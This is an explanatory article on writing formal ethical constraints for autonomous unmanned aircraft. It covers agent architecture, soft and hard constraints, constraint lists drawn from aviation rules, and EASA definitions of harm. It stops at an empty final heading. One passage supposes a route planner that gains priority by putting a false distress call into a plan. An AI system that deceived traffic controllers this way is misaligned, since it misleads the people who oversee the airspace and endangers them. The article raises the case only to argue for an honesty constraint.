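# Formal Ethical Constraints for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft

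## What an ethical constraint on an autonomous aircraft is

A formal ethical constraint states something an aircraft should not do or cause, in a form that the aircraft's software can apply. These constraints concern unmanned aircraft, particularly those that must sometimes choose what to do without a human. Usually such an aircraft has an option that harms nobody. The constraints matter when every option carries some risk of harm.

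*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that receives a low-fuel alert and can't find a safe place to land. Its planning software offers three options: a field with overhead power lines, where it may damage the lines, objects on the ground and itself; a field with people in it; or an empty public road, which the paper counts as a risk to critical infrastructure. All three also break a rule against flying below 500 feet. A system on board has to choose one before the fuel runs out.

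The difficulty of the decision depends on what is nearby. Dennis and Fisher (2024) returned to the case in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* and added an empty field, where landing breaks no constraint. The aircraft only needs to recognise the field if it is in reach, but if no such field is available, someone must have decided beforehand how the remaining harms compare.

### What the aircraft decides for itself

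Many drones never face such a choice, because a person flies them from the ground. In *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* (2012), Dubot noted that regulators distinguished remotely piloted aircraft, which a licensed pilot fully controls from elsewhere, from autonomous ones, which allow no pilot intervention in the flight. His own category was broader and included any unmanned aircraft that must, at a given time, manage its flight and make decisions without human intervention. Such an aircraft may still have a radio link and receive orders from its operator or from air traffic control. An aircraft can therefore belong to the category for only the two minutes when its link is down.

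Even in those two minutes, the program that makes the ethical choice does not operate the engine or the control surfaces. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe a three-layer architecture. The bottom layer is the hardware, such as propulsion and sensors. The middle layer is conventional flight control, the autopilot, which makes continuous small corrections and can fly the aircraft to a given destination. The top layer is the agent, the decision-making program that chooses the destination. It then leaves the flying to the autopilot and steps in again only if it must make a new decision or something goes wrong.

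The agent also receives much less detail than the autopilot, and rarely works from exact sensor readings. The control layer signals when a value has crossed a threshold, so that "fuel low" reaches the agent as a plain yes or no. This makes the agent far easier to examine, because it moves between a limited number of distinct situations that another program can search one by one. An autopilot can pass through a practically endless range of speeds and attitudes, for which engineers have long had mathematical methods and flight tests. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* supports keeping neural networks out of the agent's layer because, although they can act autonomously, their reasons are often opaque. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) likewise recommends giving such decisions to a program whose choices people can inspect and verify.

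The agent in this work has beliefs, which are its information about itself and its surroundings; goals, which it tries to bring about; and plans, which are courses of action it can choose. Computer scientists call this design BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions, where an intention is a goal the agent is actively pursuing. A programmer writes each plan in three parts: an event that triggers it, a guard that states what the agent must believe before using it, and a body that lists the steps.

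In the prototype that Dennis and colleagues built, an aircraft lining up for take-off has the goal of completing its mission. The agent polls the aircraft's sensors, and if it has no belief that the brakes have failed, it infers that all is well. That belief satisfies the guard on the next plan, so the agent requests an ordinary take-off route from a route planner. It then passes the route to the control system, which follows it.

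An agent's "beliefs", in the technical sense used here, can be false. If the agent believes a field is empty and lands on somebody lying in the grass, it has still chosen correctly given its information. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this. They set out to prove that an agent never chooses something it believes to be bad. Whether its beliefs are accurate is a separate question, though it matters more to the safety of the person in the grass.

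### When an ethical choice arises

On an ordinary flight the agent does no ethical reasoning. It follows plans that programmers wrote in advance, and Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical because someone has already verified them against the Rules of the Air, the legal rules on how aircraft fly, give way and keep clear of people and property. A slide in Dennis, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, describes the arrangement as ethical reasoning "as a fall back". The agent turns to its ethical policy, which is a set of constraints together with their ranking, in two situations:

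- no plan applies; or
- a plan applied and the agent tried it, but it does not appear to be working.

A brake failure during line-up produces the first situation. Once the agent believes that the brakes have failed, it no longer believes that all is well, so it cannot use any plan whose guard requires that belief. The second arises in another of the team's scenarios, where an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The agent's remaining plans all follow the same rule, so they would only turn it right again.

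The prototype handles both cases with one mechanism. It records the plans it has used for the current goal and does not reuse them, so if plans keep failing, it eventually runs out. The agent then sends its goal and the constraints relevant to the situation to a separate planner, which returns new plans and notes which constraints each one might break. The agent chooses among these plans. It does not share its ranking of the constraints with the planner, because the designers thought an operator might want to keep that private.

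Fisher and colleagues report checking three rules: turning right for head-on traffic, making left turns near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not taxiing without clearance. They describe these as a very small subset of the Rules of the Air. A developer who wants to assume that an aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical by default has much more to verify than these three rules.

A human pilot who sees that a right turn would lead into a glider may break the rule immediately, but an agent of this design tries the lawful turn first unless a programmer foresaw the glider and wrote a guard against it. Dennis's slides contrast such designs with "global" ones, which treat every decision as an ethical decision. A global design could consider the glider before turning, but it would also have to reason about ethics during every uneventful turn, and there is often little time to reason in the air.

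### Why a pilot's judgement has to be written down

When authorities certify a crewed aircraft, they usually assume that the pilot, given proper information and a working aircraft, will act to keep it safe, and they rarely analyze the pilot's behavior further. According to Dennis and colleagues, this means assuming that a civil pilot does not intend to use the aircraft for murder and will disregard the Rules of the Air if necessary to save a life. Dubot points out that the rules themselves allow a pilot to depart from them in the interest of safety. Pilots must judge when to do so, and they are not given a ranked list of harms.

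Pilots may break the Rules of the Air when safety requires it, but an autonomous aircraft has no pilot to make that decision. A program that contains only those rules will follow them even if that means flying into somebody. The exception therefore has to be a requirement too, alongside technical ones (the aircraft must be able to reach 10,000 feet) and legal ones. One example from Dennis and colleagues is that the aircraft will never choose to do something dangerous unless it has no other option.

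A regulator can read an agent's policy and test it before the first flight, whereas it has little choice but to trust a human pilot, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The agent chooses its actions but not its constraints or their ranking. Dennis and Fisher (2024) call this an explicitly ethical system, one that considers right and wrong when it decides but cannot set its own standard of either. Whoever develops or deploys the agent is therefore responsible for making sure that its reasoning is ethical.

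### General and concrete constraints

The word "formal" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. Logicians and computer scientists call a statement formal if it is written in a precise symbolic language, which a program can process. Moral philosophers call a principle formal if it is abstract until a particular situation gives it specific content. "Do not harm people" is formal in the philosophers' sense even in plain English, while a line of code that forbids hitting people during line-up is formal only in the logicians' sense. Dennis and colleagues used both senses in 2013, contrasting "formal" concerns with "substantive" ones. By 2024, Dennis and Fisher were using "abstract" for the philosophers' sense, which is clearer. The terms "general" and "concrete" avoid the ambiguity.

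A general constraint, such as "do not harm people", does not refer to a particular situation. The 2024 paper writes it as E*φ*, where *φ* is a statement such as "no person comes to harm". The formula means that the agent considers it unethical to allow or cause *φ* to be false. Because the definition includes "allow", the constraint still applies when an aircraft with failed brakes rolls on towards another aircraft without making a new decision.

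A concrete constraint specifies what would break a general constraint in a given context. Dennis and colleagues point out that moving ten metres to the left may put people at risk when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. In their brake-failure scenario, a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the field to the right of the runway. Here "do not harm people" becomes "do not collide with people", and turning right risks breaking it. Dennis and colleagues write a concrete constraint as E(*c*, *φ*, *i*), where *c* is the context, *φ* is the observable outcome that counts as a breach, and *i* is the rank, a whole number that is higher for worse breaches.

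In the prototype, each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, is one context. The designers assumed that they knew all the contexts in advance and that the aircraft could be in only one at a time. They also entered the concrete constraints directly, without linking them to the general constraints behind them. The program therefore cannot detect that "do not collide with people" fails to cover other ways of harming people, such as dropping a part on them, so whoever writes the constraints has to find these gaps.

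### Hard and soft constraints, and the notes attached to plans

A hard constraint removes any plan that breaks it. If "do not taxi without clearance" is a hard constraint, an agent without clearance discards every plan that involves moving, and the aircraft waits where it is. The best-known precedent is the "ethical governor" that Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes it as generally credited with being the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. The governor intercepts each proposed use of lethal force and blocks it if it violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unfulfilled.

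A veto makes sense when doing nothing is acceptable. A weapon can hold its fire and a taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft nearly out of fuel must come down somewhere. If the low-flying rule were a veto, it would rule out all three landing sites in the fuel-low case and leave the agent with no plan for where to come down.

Dennis and colleagues therefore make their constraints soft, meaning that the agent may break one when every other plan is at least as bad. For example, an agent may break "Do not damage your own aircraft" by bending a wing to avoid hitting a person. The other constraints still apply when one is broken, so an aircraft that has to drop below 500 feet must still avoid people on the way down.

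To apply any of this, the agent needs an annotation for each plan, which lists the constraints that the plan risks breaking. In the fuel-low case, the annotation for the plan to land among people lists "do not collide with people" and the 500-foot rule. It does not record how many people are in the field or how likely the aircraft is to hit one.

The published demonstrations are also weakest in how they obtain the annotations. Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in planner for each scenario, with the plans and their annotations already in it, rather than a general planner. Their prototype therefore shows that an agent can choose well once it has a correct annotation, but not that an aircraft could work out from a camera image and a map that there are people in the field below. Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey found the same gap across the research area, with case studies either gathering evidence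 by very simple means or having it supplied ready-made.

### Where the approach came from

In 2012 Dubot, at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, made an early attempt at such a list for civil aircraft. He drew up eight rules from the Rules of the Air, the stated aims of air traffic management and earlier work on robot ethics, and planned to put them into logic later. Dennis, Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster, then all at the University of Liverpool, followed in 2013 with a working agent. They took their scenarios from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the longer journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues claim that the agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". *Formal Raising* (2026) describes a different approach by Ghosh and Smith,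 which sorts actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden and uses an unmanned aircraft as the test case.

### What civil drones decide now

Today's civil drones have simpler fallbacks. European operators assess the risk of a flight with a method called SORA. EASA (2025), the European aviation safety agency, adopted version 2.5 and kept the guidance for version 2.0 in force. The version 2.0 text from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, lists returning home, manual control and landing at a pre-determined site as contingency procedures. If the operation is out of control, the emergency procedures include landing as soon as possible or deliberately ending the flight with a flight termination system. Software can carry out all of these except manual control, though the list does not specify whether software or a pilot should. Returning home leaves much less to decide than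 choosing between a road and a field of people, because someone has set the destination before take-off.

In the United States, the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) lists automated contingency management software among the advances that led to drone-specific regulation. DLA Piper (2025) reported that under the agency's proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, "flight coordinators" would give high-level commands through automated systems instead of controlling the aircraft directly. It also reported that industry groups objected to losing manual control. The final rule was due by 7 December 2026 and was still under review, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

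## Choosing which constraints go on the list

An agent can only avoid harms that somebody has listed. If the list omits animals, the agent will treat a field full of cows as empty. Published lists for unmanned aircraft run from four items to twenty-three, because their writers started from different material and had different purposes.

### Eight rules from aviation documents

Dubot started with the Rules of the Air and picked out five topics that could apply to an aircraft without a pilot:

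- Safety: the aircraft must not endanger people or property. Over a town, for example, it flies high enough to land in an emergency without hurting anybody below.
- Priority: converging aircraft give way according to their type and situation, and an aircraft in distress goes ahead of all others.
- Communication: the aircraft follows air traffic instructions, reports its position, and tries every other channel if the radio fails.
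- Predictability: it files a flight plan and keeps to it as far as possible. If it can't, it does something that controllers can anticipate, such as holding its heading and speed.
- Emergency: it follows set procedures when something fails or another aircraft intercepts it.

Even these familiar rules are hard for a machine to follow. To give way correctly, the aircraft must have its own type on record and detect whether it is in an emergency and whether the aircraft converging on it is landing or in distress.

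Dubot did not think the Rules of the Air were enough. He cited a 2007 estimate that only 30 per cent of the regulations for crewed aircraft applied to unmanned ones as they stood, while 54 per cent might apply or need revision and 16 per cent did not apply. The rules also do not explain the values behind them. For those, he used the eleven performance areas by which the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, judges air traffic management. These include safety, capacity, cost-effectiveness, the environment and fair access to airspace. He then looked at codes for robots, including Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter and a set of proposed standards on safety, security, traceability, identification and privacy.

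From all this he wrote eight rules for the aircraft in flight. In paraphrase:

1. Do not operate in a way that could injure a person, and do not let a person be injured without using the controls or functions meant to prevent or lessen the injury.
2. Stay in continuous contact with set parties and obey authorised people, such as the operator and air traffic services, unless this conflicts with rule 1.
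3. Protect yourself and other human property, on the ground and in the air, unless this conflicts with rules 1 or 2.
4. Behave predictably, following your route or a pre-programmed alternative, unless every such option conflicts with rules 1 to 3.
5. Deal with surrounding traffic according to the requirements of the airspace, the priority rules and the emergency and interception procedures, unless this conflicts with rules 1 to 3.
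6. Always know your identity and status, and state them honestly on request or when necessary.
7. Do not significantly reduce the performance of the air traffic system as a whole (safety, security, environment, cost, capacity and quality of service) unless rules 1 to 3 require it.
8. Keep a complete record of everything you do.

Rule 7 is the weakest of these, at least as an instruction to an aircraft. Rules 1 and 4 already cover safety and predictability, and the aircraft could follow rule 7 only by estimating how its own detour would affect other traffic. Dubot imagined algorithms that would simulate these effects. He called the whole list a starting point and named some of its gaps. Somebody still had to decide which controls rule 1 refers to and what counts as an honest answer under rule 6.

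He also sketched a shorter set, in case the eight rules produced too many conflicts. It requires the aircraft to stay in contact and obey authorised people, to avoid endangering people or property, and to behave predictably. This order puts obedience ahead of safety, the reverse of the longer list. The shorter set is easier to explain, but it places people and property under one rule. In the low-fuel case, an agent using it could not rank landing among people as worse than damaging a power line.

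### Four constraints and three scenarios

Dennis and colleagues gave their prototype four general constraints: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage the aircraft, and do not damage property. They offered these only as examples to show their method working in civil settings. Most of the detail is in the scenarios they developed from their talks with the navigator and the private pilot.

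The concrete constraints in those scenarios do not match the four headings very well. In the brake-failure case, "do not collide with manned aircraft" is listed separately from "do not collide with people", though the main reason for avoiding a manned aircraft is presumably the people in it. In the fuel-low case, critical infrastructure is listed separately from other objects on the ground. When an unknown aircraft approaches head-on, two of the four entries are Rules of the Air (turning right and the 500-foot rule), and an aircraft can break either one without harming anybody or anything. Animals do not appear in any of the three cases.

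It is worth using both the four headings and the scenarios to draw up the list, because the headings alone would have produced nothing specific about public roads and the scenarios alone would have left out animals. It is also worth returning to the headings after each new scenario to check whether they cover the harm it revealed.

### Twenty-three properties from rules and interviews

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) sets out 23 properties for an agent flying a simulated unmanned aircraft. Each property is a logical statement about the agent that a model checker can test by searching every state the program can reach. The team wanted evidence to show a regulator.

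The first seven properties come from the United Kingdom's Rules of the Air. The next fourteen come from "airmanship", meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule. The team drew these fourteen from interviews with experts. Property 22 restates the 500-foot rule in terms of measured distance. Property 23 requires the agent to delete old beliefs about its fuel level so that it does not hold two different ones.

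The rule on head-on traffic shows how much a legal sentence can change when somebody puts it into logic. The law requires each aircraft to alter course to the right. The property reads:

□(B(exec, intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))

The box means "always", the diamond means "now or at some later point", B means "believes", and exec is the agent. The formula means that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is on a collision course with it, it will eventually believe that it has switched to its emergency-avoidance phase. The formula sets no deadline for that second belief. It also omits the right turn, because Webster and colleagues leave the turn to the route planner and assume that the planner gets it right.

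The team uses the same formula for two more rules: the duty to take all possible measures against a collision, and the ban on flying dangerously close to other aircraft. In their design, the agent can respond to any of the three rules only by switching phase. The team splits the rule against taxiing without permission into three formulas, for taxiing, lining up and taking off. In each, the agent must believe it has clearance for what it believes it is doing.

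Airmanship was harder to specify. One property requires the agent to have a belief about its fuel level before it starts to taxi, but even an agent that believes its tank is nearly empty satisfies it. Webster and colleagues also had to state rules that pilots take for granted, such as that the agent should stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete.

Many of these properties are useful for checking a program but don't help the agent choose between harms. Seven of them, for instance, require the agent to keep requesting updates from its subsystems on fuel, position, air traffic control and so on, which it should do whether it turns left or right off the runway.

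### What each source finds and misses

The law is the obvious place to start, because it is public and a regulator will expect the aircraft to follow it. But Webster and colleagues warn that the Rules of the Air are not necessarily complete, accurate or consistent with one another. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023), commenting on Webster's work, adds that some passages can be read in several ways and that formalising all of the rules would not be practical.

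Rules written for people can also lose their meaning when they are translated into software. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) turns a safety code for model aircraft into logic. The code forbids careless or reckless flying. A program can't easily observe carelessness, so the logical version infers it from past violations, which are not the same as carelessness. The code also forbids flying under the influence of alcohol, a rule that an autonomous aircraft cannot break.

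Privacy is one area where legal coverage is uneven. *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a survey of civil uses, reports a finding that American, European and British law did not adequately address the effects of drone surveillance on privacy and civil liberties. Yet when *Survey on UAV Cellular Communications* (2018) sorted national drone regulations under six headings, "ethical constraints" was the heading that covered data protection and privacy. A regulator who is given a list of ethical constraints may therefore expect it to address cameras, which none of the four constraints from Dennis and colleagues mentions.

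Pilots know things that the rules omit, such as when to divert because of the weather. Interviews can reveal this knowledge, especially when the questions are about particular situations. But pilots formed their habits in aircraft with people on board. A pilot who chooses a field for a forced landing is at risk in that landing, while an unmanned aircraft can attempt one that no pilot would survive. Pilots may also overlook what matters to people on the ground.

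Ethical theory provides distinctions that rulebooks and pilots are unlikely to spell out, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. Its broad categories can also reveal gaps in the list. However, it doesn't cover operational details such as runway lights, and scholars disagree about which theory a machine should follow. Dennis and colleagues name two that people generally consider the best suited: act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its overall results, and deontological ethics, which judges it by duties.

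Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015), in *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents*, work from cases instead, because they hold that ethical decisions only make sense in a context. In one case, a failing drone can crash at only two sites, a small village or an outpost where the operator's relatives are, and the operator has the authority to choose. A list of harms does not cover whether the aircraft should accept an order from somebody with a personal stake. They define an ethical conflict as one in which a person may lose privacy or dignity. This definition usefully adds harms that lists of collisions leave out, but it poorly describes an aircraft crashing into a village.

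Consultation can reveal concerns that the other sources miss, provided the right people are consulted. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020) describes brainstorming sessions in which firefighters in South Bend suggested uses for the drones, including marking hotspots with lasers. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (2024) reports that data protection came up as a problem in a later field trial. But firefighters are the drone's users, and they can't speak for the people whose gardens it crosses on the way to the fire.

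### Newer ways of consulting people

Methods from 2025 and 2026 make consultation more systematic. They were developed for other machines, but much of the procedure would suit an aircraft. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of what the machine can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users then agree on principles and, for each one, find a proxy that the machine can observe. For a home-care robot, the proxy for respecting a person's autonomy is whether the person assents, which the robot can check by asking and using voice recognition. The result is a rule with a trigger, a response and an exception: when somebody is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent.

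*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) also recommends drawing on varied groups, using prototypes and invented users to prompt discussion. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) describes starting from deliberately cautious assumptions about what people value and revising them until the people concerned are satisfied. *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which uses a factory as its example, lists each group's values separately. A manager, for example, may want to hold employees accountable for accidents. Separate lists reveal conflicts between groups before anybody writes the final requirements. Somebody still has to decide which value comes first, and the paper leaves much of that process to future work.

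*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that people's ethical preferences are rarely fully known, precise or stable, so designers should specify how a system learns and updates them while it runs. Making such updates in flight would be awkward for an aircraft whose policy a regulator had approved before take-off, and revising the list between flights is easier to defend.

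Stakeholders who are satisfied with a model may still have approved something they did not intend. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a smart-home controller that followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about acts with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad effect must not be the means to a good one. The designers scored having the lights on as −1, for the energy used, and people being safe as +10. They then tested a fire at night, when people needed the lights on to see their way out. Because the lights counted as a bad effect and were the means of escape, the controller judged the evacuation impermissible. Each number and causal link looked reasonable on its own, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have missed the problem when asked to sign off the model.

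For an aircraft, this suggests asking people to approve the wording of the constraints and also showing them what the agent would do in particular scenarios. Someone who approves "do not damage critical infrastructure" may object when they see the aircraft avoid an empty road and come down on a school playing field.

### Four tests for including an item

These sources will produce more candidates than an agent can use. Four questions help to cut them down:

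- Can the aircraft detect a breach, or foresee one?
- Can its choice of plan make a difference?
- Is the item distinct from the others on the list?
- Does it belong to the aircraft, or to its designer or operator?

If the aircraft can't detect a breach of a constraint, the person writing the constraint can sometimes add a sensor or substitute something the aircraft can detect. When a rule requires a capability the machine lacks, Calinescu and colleagues revisit the machine's capabilities, and they accept that some machines should not go ahead because no workable combination of rules and capabilities exists. A substitute can be crude as long as its errors are on the safe side. Treating every building as occupied meets this condition, since it errs by making the aircraft overcautious at weekends. Inferring recklessness from past violations does not, because it misses every reckless first offender.

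A constraint belongs on the list only if some available plans break it and others don't. Otherwise it has no effect on which plan the agent chooses. This excludes most of the airmanship properties and the rule about alcohol. The selection also depends on when the agent consults the list. If it does so only as a fallback, a constraint on routine flying would go unused until an emergency, so it would have to go into the ordinary plans instead.

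Overlapping items lead to double counting. If a list contains both "do not collide with people" and "do not injure people", the risk of hitting one pedestrian counts against a plan twice, and the agent may reject that plan for one that is no better. Software can find some overlaps. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that analyses sets of rules like the care robot's, and reports that its new components helped users understand and resolve faults. The trial covered four case studies but had only four users, so the evidence is limited.

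Such tools also look for conflicts. The care robot must call the emergency services when the smoke alarm goes off, but it must wait a few minutes if a person on the floor refuses help. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the wait. Conflicts need different treatment in an aircraft with soft constraints, where they are normal and the ranking is there to settle them. Removing every possible conflict from the list would leave no constraints for the fuel-low case.

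Constraints that are someone else's responsibility should move to another document. Dubot left security, privacy and interoperability to designers and operators because they seemed difficult to implement on the aircraft. That is reasonable if a designer or operator then takes them on, but each party may assume that another has done so. A written record of who is responsible for each rejected constraint is a simple precaution.

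### Five candidates

Traceability, Dubot's rule 8, does not belong on the agent's list. The aircraft can detect whether its recorder is working, but its choice of plan rarely affects the record. Coming down at sea might lose the recorder, but the aircraft should not land on a crowded beach to save its log. The designer should fit a recorder that survives a crash, and the operator can make a working recorder a condition of take-off.

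Privacy constraints should cover how the aircraft picks a route and points its camera, since the designer handles the encryption and storage of images and the operator decides who may see them. The aircraft can't tell whether a person in a garden minds being filmed, but it can compare its position with a map of places where it should not record. A usable constraint would be "do not record over marked places unless the camera is needed to avoid harm". The exception is there because an aircraft looking for a place to land may need the camera to see whether anybody is there.

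It is less clear whether noise belongs on the list. Dubot's list covers it only through the word "environment" in rule 7. An aircraft can't measure its own noise at ground level, but it can estimate the disturbance from its height, its power setting and a map of housing, and a different route would reduce it. The disturbance also depends on the propellers, which the designer chooses, and the hours of flight, which the operator chooses. If the aircraft plans its own routes, it should account for noise in its ordinary planning. In an emergency, noise would matter only when two plans were otherwise equal, and a writer who wants a short list can leave it off.

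Honest identification passes all four tests if identity is separated from status. An aircraft's serial number is fixed by design, but its status changes during the flight, and it could gain by lying about it. Under the priority rules, traffic gives way to an aircraft in distress, so a planner seeking a quick route could include a false distress call in one of its plans. Dubot left "honestly" undefined, but a narrow definition is enough here. The agent must never send a status that it does not believe, which it can check against its own beliefs without any sensor. The constraint could even be a hard one, since it is difficult to think of a case in which an aircraft would have to lie.

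A duty to help others in distress is the hardest of the five. Dubot suggested a "Good Samaritan Law" for some missions, by analogy with the duty of ships to assist one another, and a trace of it remains in his rule 1. A suitably equipped aircraft can detect distress and choose to act on it, for example by relaying a distress call or circling over a casualty. Whether the duty is distinct depends on how the other constraints are worded. A general constraint such as "no person comes to harm" also covers harm that the aircraft allows, so it already includes people the aircraft could have helped, whereas "do not collide with people" does not.

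An unlimited duty to help would also keep a delivery drone from its mission, because somebody within range may always need help. Calinescu and colleagues call a set of rules over-restrictive when it prevents the machine from doing its job. Their rule format lets the duty have exceptions, so an aircraft that receives a distress call would relay it and stay within radio range unless fuel is low or the operator orders otherwise. An agent that consults its ethical constraints only when its plans fail would never apply this one, because somebody else's distress call does not interrupt its own flight. The duty therefore has to be an ordinary plan triggered by the distress call. Before writing it, the operator should check what the law already requires, because Dubot's comparison with ships does not settle what is required of an aircraft.

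## Stating harm to people and property so that the aircraft can detect it

Someone has to restate "do not harm people" as events that an aircraft can observe or predict, because the aircraft has no sensor for harm itself. Each concrete constraint has to use information available to the aircraft, which may come from a camera, a radar, a map and a record of its own position.

### From a general constraint to concrete ones

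Dennis and colleagues gave the example of a ten-metre move to the left that is risky when the aircraft is on the ground and harmless when it is in the air. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, restate it as a constraint that forbids the move while the aircraft is on the ground. This constraint is too strict, since an aircraft alone on an empty apron can safely move left. The constraint should specify the outcome to avoid, hitting a person, and leave the planner to compute which moves lead to it.

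To find these outcomes, the writer asks, for each context, whom the aircraft could hurt and how. During taxiing, it could hurt staff on foot and people in vehicles or other aircraft. In cruise, it could hurt only people aboard other aircraft, unless a part falls off. In an emergency landing, it could again hurt people on the ground, and it is moving faster than during taxiing and has fewer places it can steer to.

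Each answer becomes an entry E(*c*, *φ*, *i*). For example, "The aircraft hits a person while taxiing" becomes E(taxiing, hits a person, 3). The ranks in this table come from the three scenarios of Dennis and colleagues, with their line-up case used for taxiing and their head-on case for cruise. The last column suggests what a planner would need to know.

| Context *c* | Breach *φ* | Rank *i* | Information needed |
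|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Hits a manned aircraft | 4 | Position and movement of nearby aircraft |
| Taxiing | Hits a person | 3 | Positions of people near the path |
| Taxiing | Hits airport hardware | 2 | Map of lights and signs |
| Cruise | Hits another aircraft | 4 | Course and height of traffic |
| Cruise | Hits an object on the ground | 3 | Terrain and obstacle map |
| Emergency landing | Hits a person | 5 | Whether anybody is at the site |
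| Emergency landing | Damages critical infrastructure | 4 | Map of infrastructure |
| Emergency landing | Hits an object on the ground | 3 | Camera image or obstacle map |

Ranks can be compared only within the same context. Hitting a person has rank 3 during taxiing and rank 5 in an emergency landing because the two lists have different entries, not because a person matters more in an emergency landing.

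It also helps to write the breach itself instead of a prohibition. Dennis and colleagues define *φ* as the outcome that counts as a breach but then list prohibitions, such as "do not stay above 500 feet rule" in the head-on case. Taken literally, that tells the aircraft to fly low. A more serious problem is that their code listing for the brake failure numbers the ranks in the opposite direction from the text. A programmer who copied those numbers and treated higher as worse would build an agent that prefers to continue straight into the manned aircraft.

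### Which people count

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) limits the SORA risk assessment to only fatal injuries to third parties on the ground and in the air. EASA reasons that deaths are easy to count because death is well defined and almost never goes unreported. This suits a regulator comparing accident rates, but an agent choosing a field to land in can't predict whether the person it hits will die or break a leg, and it should avoid both. The condition "hits a person" covers both outcomes, and a planner can check a path against it.

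SORA defines its safety target for people in the air by mid-air collisions instead of deaths. The agent may detect another aircraft without knowing how many people are aboard, which is a good reason to do the same and keep "hits a manned aircraft" as a separate entry. SORA leaves collisions between two unmanned aircraft to a future revision. On an ethical list, these collisions fit better under property, provided that another entry covers falling wreckage.

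The constraint should apply regardless of which aircraft has right of way. AVweb reports that the FAA's proposed rule would require manned aircraft that don't broadcast their position to yield to drones in some circumstances. A pilot who failed to yield would have broken the rule, but the people on board would be in just as much danger.

The rules also separate people who take part in an operation from bystanders. EASA's *Who is an ‘uninvolved person’?* counts people as involved only if they have given explicit consent, have received instructions for an emergency, and are free to watch the drone and get out of its way. A notice on a concert ticket is not enough to make someone involved. The British CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions* likewise treats people as uninvolved if they are not participating or have not received clear instructions.

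An aircraft can't observe consent, so the cautious default is to treat everybody as uninvolved and let the operator mark exceptions before the flight, perhaps by giving crew members a radio beacon. The staff member who strayed onto the field in the brake-failure case works at the airport, but she is a bystander under these definitions unless she agreed to take part and the operator briefed her. Even a marked crew member can stop counting as involved. According to EASA's *Flying Drones close to people*, involved people should not be talking on the phone or eating, and the aircraft could not detect either activity from a beacon.

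Separate entries for involved and uninvolved people are useful only if the policy ranks them differently. SORA provides some basis for doing so, because its safety target covers only uninvolved people. But people who consent to stand near a drone have not agreed that it should land on them rather than on someone uninvolved.

A list of collisions misses the harm a drone can cause without touching anything. EASA's definition counts a driver as uninvolved when a drone flies over the car, because the drone could distract the driver and cause an accident. The list for an aircraft that heads for a road when its fuel is low therefore needs another entry, such as "flies low over moving traffic".

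EASA defines a crowd as people packed too tightly to move away freely, however many there are. Its examples include beaches and parks on a sunny day and shopping streets during opening hours. The aircraft could identify many of these places from a map, the time and a weather report before its camera detects anyone.

Some legal limits are already in a form that an agent can check. For one class of small drone, EASA's general rule requires a horizontal distance from uninvolved people of at least the drone's flying height, and never less than 30 metres. A slow-flight mode reduces the minimum to 5 metres. Given its height and the person's position, the aircraft can use a simple comparison to check whether it is closer than its height allows.

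### Ordinary property and critical infrastructure

Regulators find critical infrastructure harder to handle than people. EASA leaves damage to infrastructure out of SORA because countries differ in how sensitive they are to it, and asks for a separate risk assessment with the organisations responsible for the infrastructure. But an ICAO description of SORA lists damage to critical infrastructure as a third type of harm. A constraint writer who cites SORA should therefore check which text the regulator uses.

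A camera can show a mast, but not whether it serves one farm or a region's ambulance service. The aircraft therefore needs a map of infrastructure marked by people who know what each structure serves, and the separate assessment that EASA recommends is a sensible time to make one. Anything not on the map can count as ordinary property, which also prevents double counting. In the low-fuel case, the field with power lines breaks both the infrastructure constraint and the constraint on objects on the ground. If those objects are the power lines themselves, the same harm is counted twice.

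Dennis and colleagues annotate a landing on an empty public road with damage to critical infrastructure, but a light aircraft might block the road for an hour without damaging it. Wording the breach as "damages or blocks" would describe the harm better.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

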